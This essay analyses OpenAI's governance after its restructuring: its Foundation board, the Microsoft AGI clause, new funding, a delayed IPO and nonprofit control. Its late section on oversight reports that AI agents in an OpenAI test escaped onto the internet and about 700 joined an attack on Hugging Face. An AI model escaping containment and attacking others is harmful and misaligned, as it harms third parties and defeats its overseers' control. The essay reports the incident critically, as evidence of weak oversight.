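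Both states required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the condition. Two other directors appointed that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are large customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

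Another critic, the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, because neither organization explicitly includes it in its mission. The certificate's rule on safety decisions partly addresses this objection by forbidding directors to trade safety against profit, though it does not add safety to the mission.

Most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. They approve the company's budget and hear its sales forecasts, so they are unlikely to shut down its best product without considering the consequences. The two directors who serve only the charity cannot outvote them. Critics dislike the overlap for this reason, and investors have reason to like it.

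### The end of the AGI clause

The October 2025 agreement removed most of the risk that a declaration of AGI had posed to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. A confirmed declaration could still end some other terms, including the requirement that OpenAI pay Microsoft a share of its revenue.

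Willison reports that the companies amended the agreement again in April 2026, so that those payments would run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. After that change, a declaration of AGI would have had little remaining effect on the agreement.

The nonprofit lost more from the recapitalization than Microsoft gained. Not For Private Gain says the Foundation can now govern AGI only by approving safety decisions and choosing directors, and calls this "a poignant loss". Other investors also benefited, because they no longer had to fear that their stake would exclude AGI, which would be OpenAI's most valuable product.

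The Charter's promise to stop competing and help a safer rival still stands. Both states required OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, but the promise is not in the certificate, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company. Shareholders still have reason to take the promise seriously, because preventing a dangerous race is arguably a safety decision, in which case the directors would have to ignore its cost.

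### New money and a delayed listing

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The amount raised was nearly five times what investors had paid in under the old terms from October 2024 to August 2025. If the valuation included the new money and all of that money bought new shares, the round would have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 to about 22 percent, worth $190 billion. Not For Private Gain puts the stake at close to $200 billion.

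The round fits OpenAI's earlier argument that investors would need ordinary shares before they committed money on this scale. It doesn't prove the argument, since OpenAI's business had also grown and nobody knows how much it would have raised with the caps in place. The round is better evidence that investors would accept nonprofit control, because they put in the largest sum in OpenAI's history while a charity appointed every director and could halt the release of any model.

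On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (IPO), according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. An IPO would let ordinary savers buy shares and let earlier investors sell theirs easily. Within weeks, OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay to 2027, with Altman holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. The report hurt SoftBank's shares, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

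Altman ruled out a 2026 public offering that September, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended the nonprofit's role more warmly than in 2025, when he was looking forward to a normal capital structure. He said OpenAI had put up with an "incredibly complicated structure" because it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

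The delay could be an example of such a decision, since it makes funds wait for an easy way to sell. But there were also ordinary financial reasons for it. Ma notes that the war with Iran had unsettled markets, and that shares of Elon Musk's SpaceX had jumped after its own listing and then tumbled. TMTPost's *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市*, from a Chinese business site, attributes the delay partly to OpenAI's still unusual structure. No investor is on record as asking for the structure to change before a listing.

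### The control objection returns

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, campaigned to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control and pressed California to intervene in the restructuring. The coalition is now warning investors about that control. In July 2026 it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company fully disclosed the risks of its governance.

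Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) make the coalition's case in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They expect many buyers to be surprised that a charity controls the company. They stress that the Foundation must put its mission before the share price, and that it could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still control the board. The people choosing the directors would then lose nothing if the shares fell. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI.

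They describe OpenAI as the first 501(c)(3) charity to take public a company it controls. Hershey is a partial precedent. A charitable trust controlled the chocolate maker when the company listed its shares in 1927, but section 501(c)(3) did not yet exist.

The law already requires much of what the coalition wants. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its material risks and attach its certificate of incorporation, so buyers will be able to read about Class N. It is less clear whether OpenAI must describe possible consequences, such as how much revenue it would lose if the safety committee blocked a major model for six months. OpenAI's draft may already do so, but the company can keep the draft confidential until shortly before it starts marketing the shares.

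In September 2026 Not For Private Gain made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Foundation was exercising too little oversight. Its main evidence was a security failure that summer. AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped onto the internet, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

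The group could not establish whether the safety committee had known about any of this. It also found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Most of this evidence is a lack of public information, which one would expect if the committee had done very little, but it may have done more than OpenAI has disclosed.

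The two warnings are compatible. Class N and the safety committee give the Foundation great power over shareholders' money, and so far it has used that power sparingly. A buyer has to guess whether this will last. Another serious accident, a lawsuit by an attorney general or a few more directors like Christiano could make the Foundation stricter.

Investors can at least put a rough price on such a risk. Suppose a buyer sees one chance in ten that the Foundation will stop a product and cut OpenAI's value by 30 percent. That should lower the price the buyer will pay by

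0.10 × 0.30 = 3 percent,

or $30 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. With the invented odds used earlier, a 10x cap removed more than half of the expected return. If buyers see the risk in anything like these terms, they will ask for a somewhat lower price rather than refuse to invest.

Investors can compare OpenAI with Anthropic, whose shares are also uncapped and whose investors do not choose most of the board either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, can elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic also filed for a listing in 2026, so it must explain to buyers why people with no money at stake have this power. But a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, whereas OpenAI's shareholders cannot take Class N away from the Foundation.
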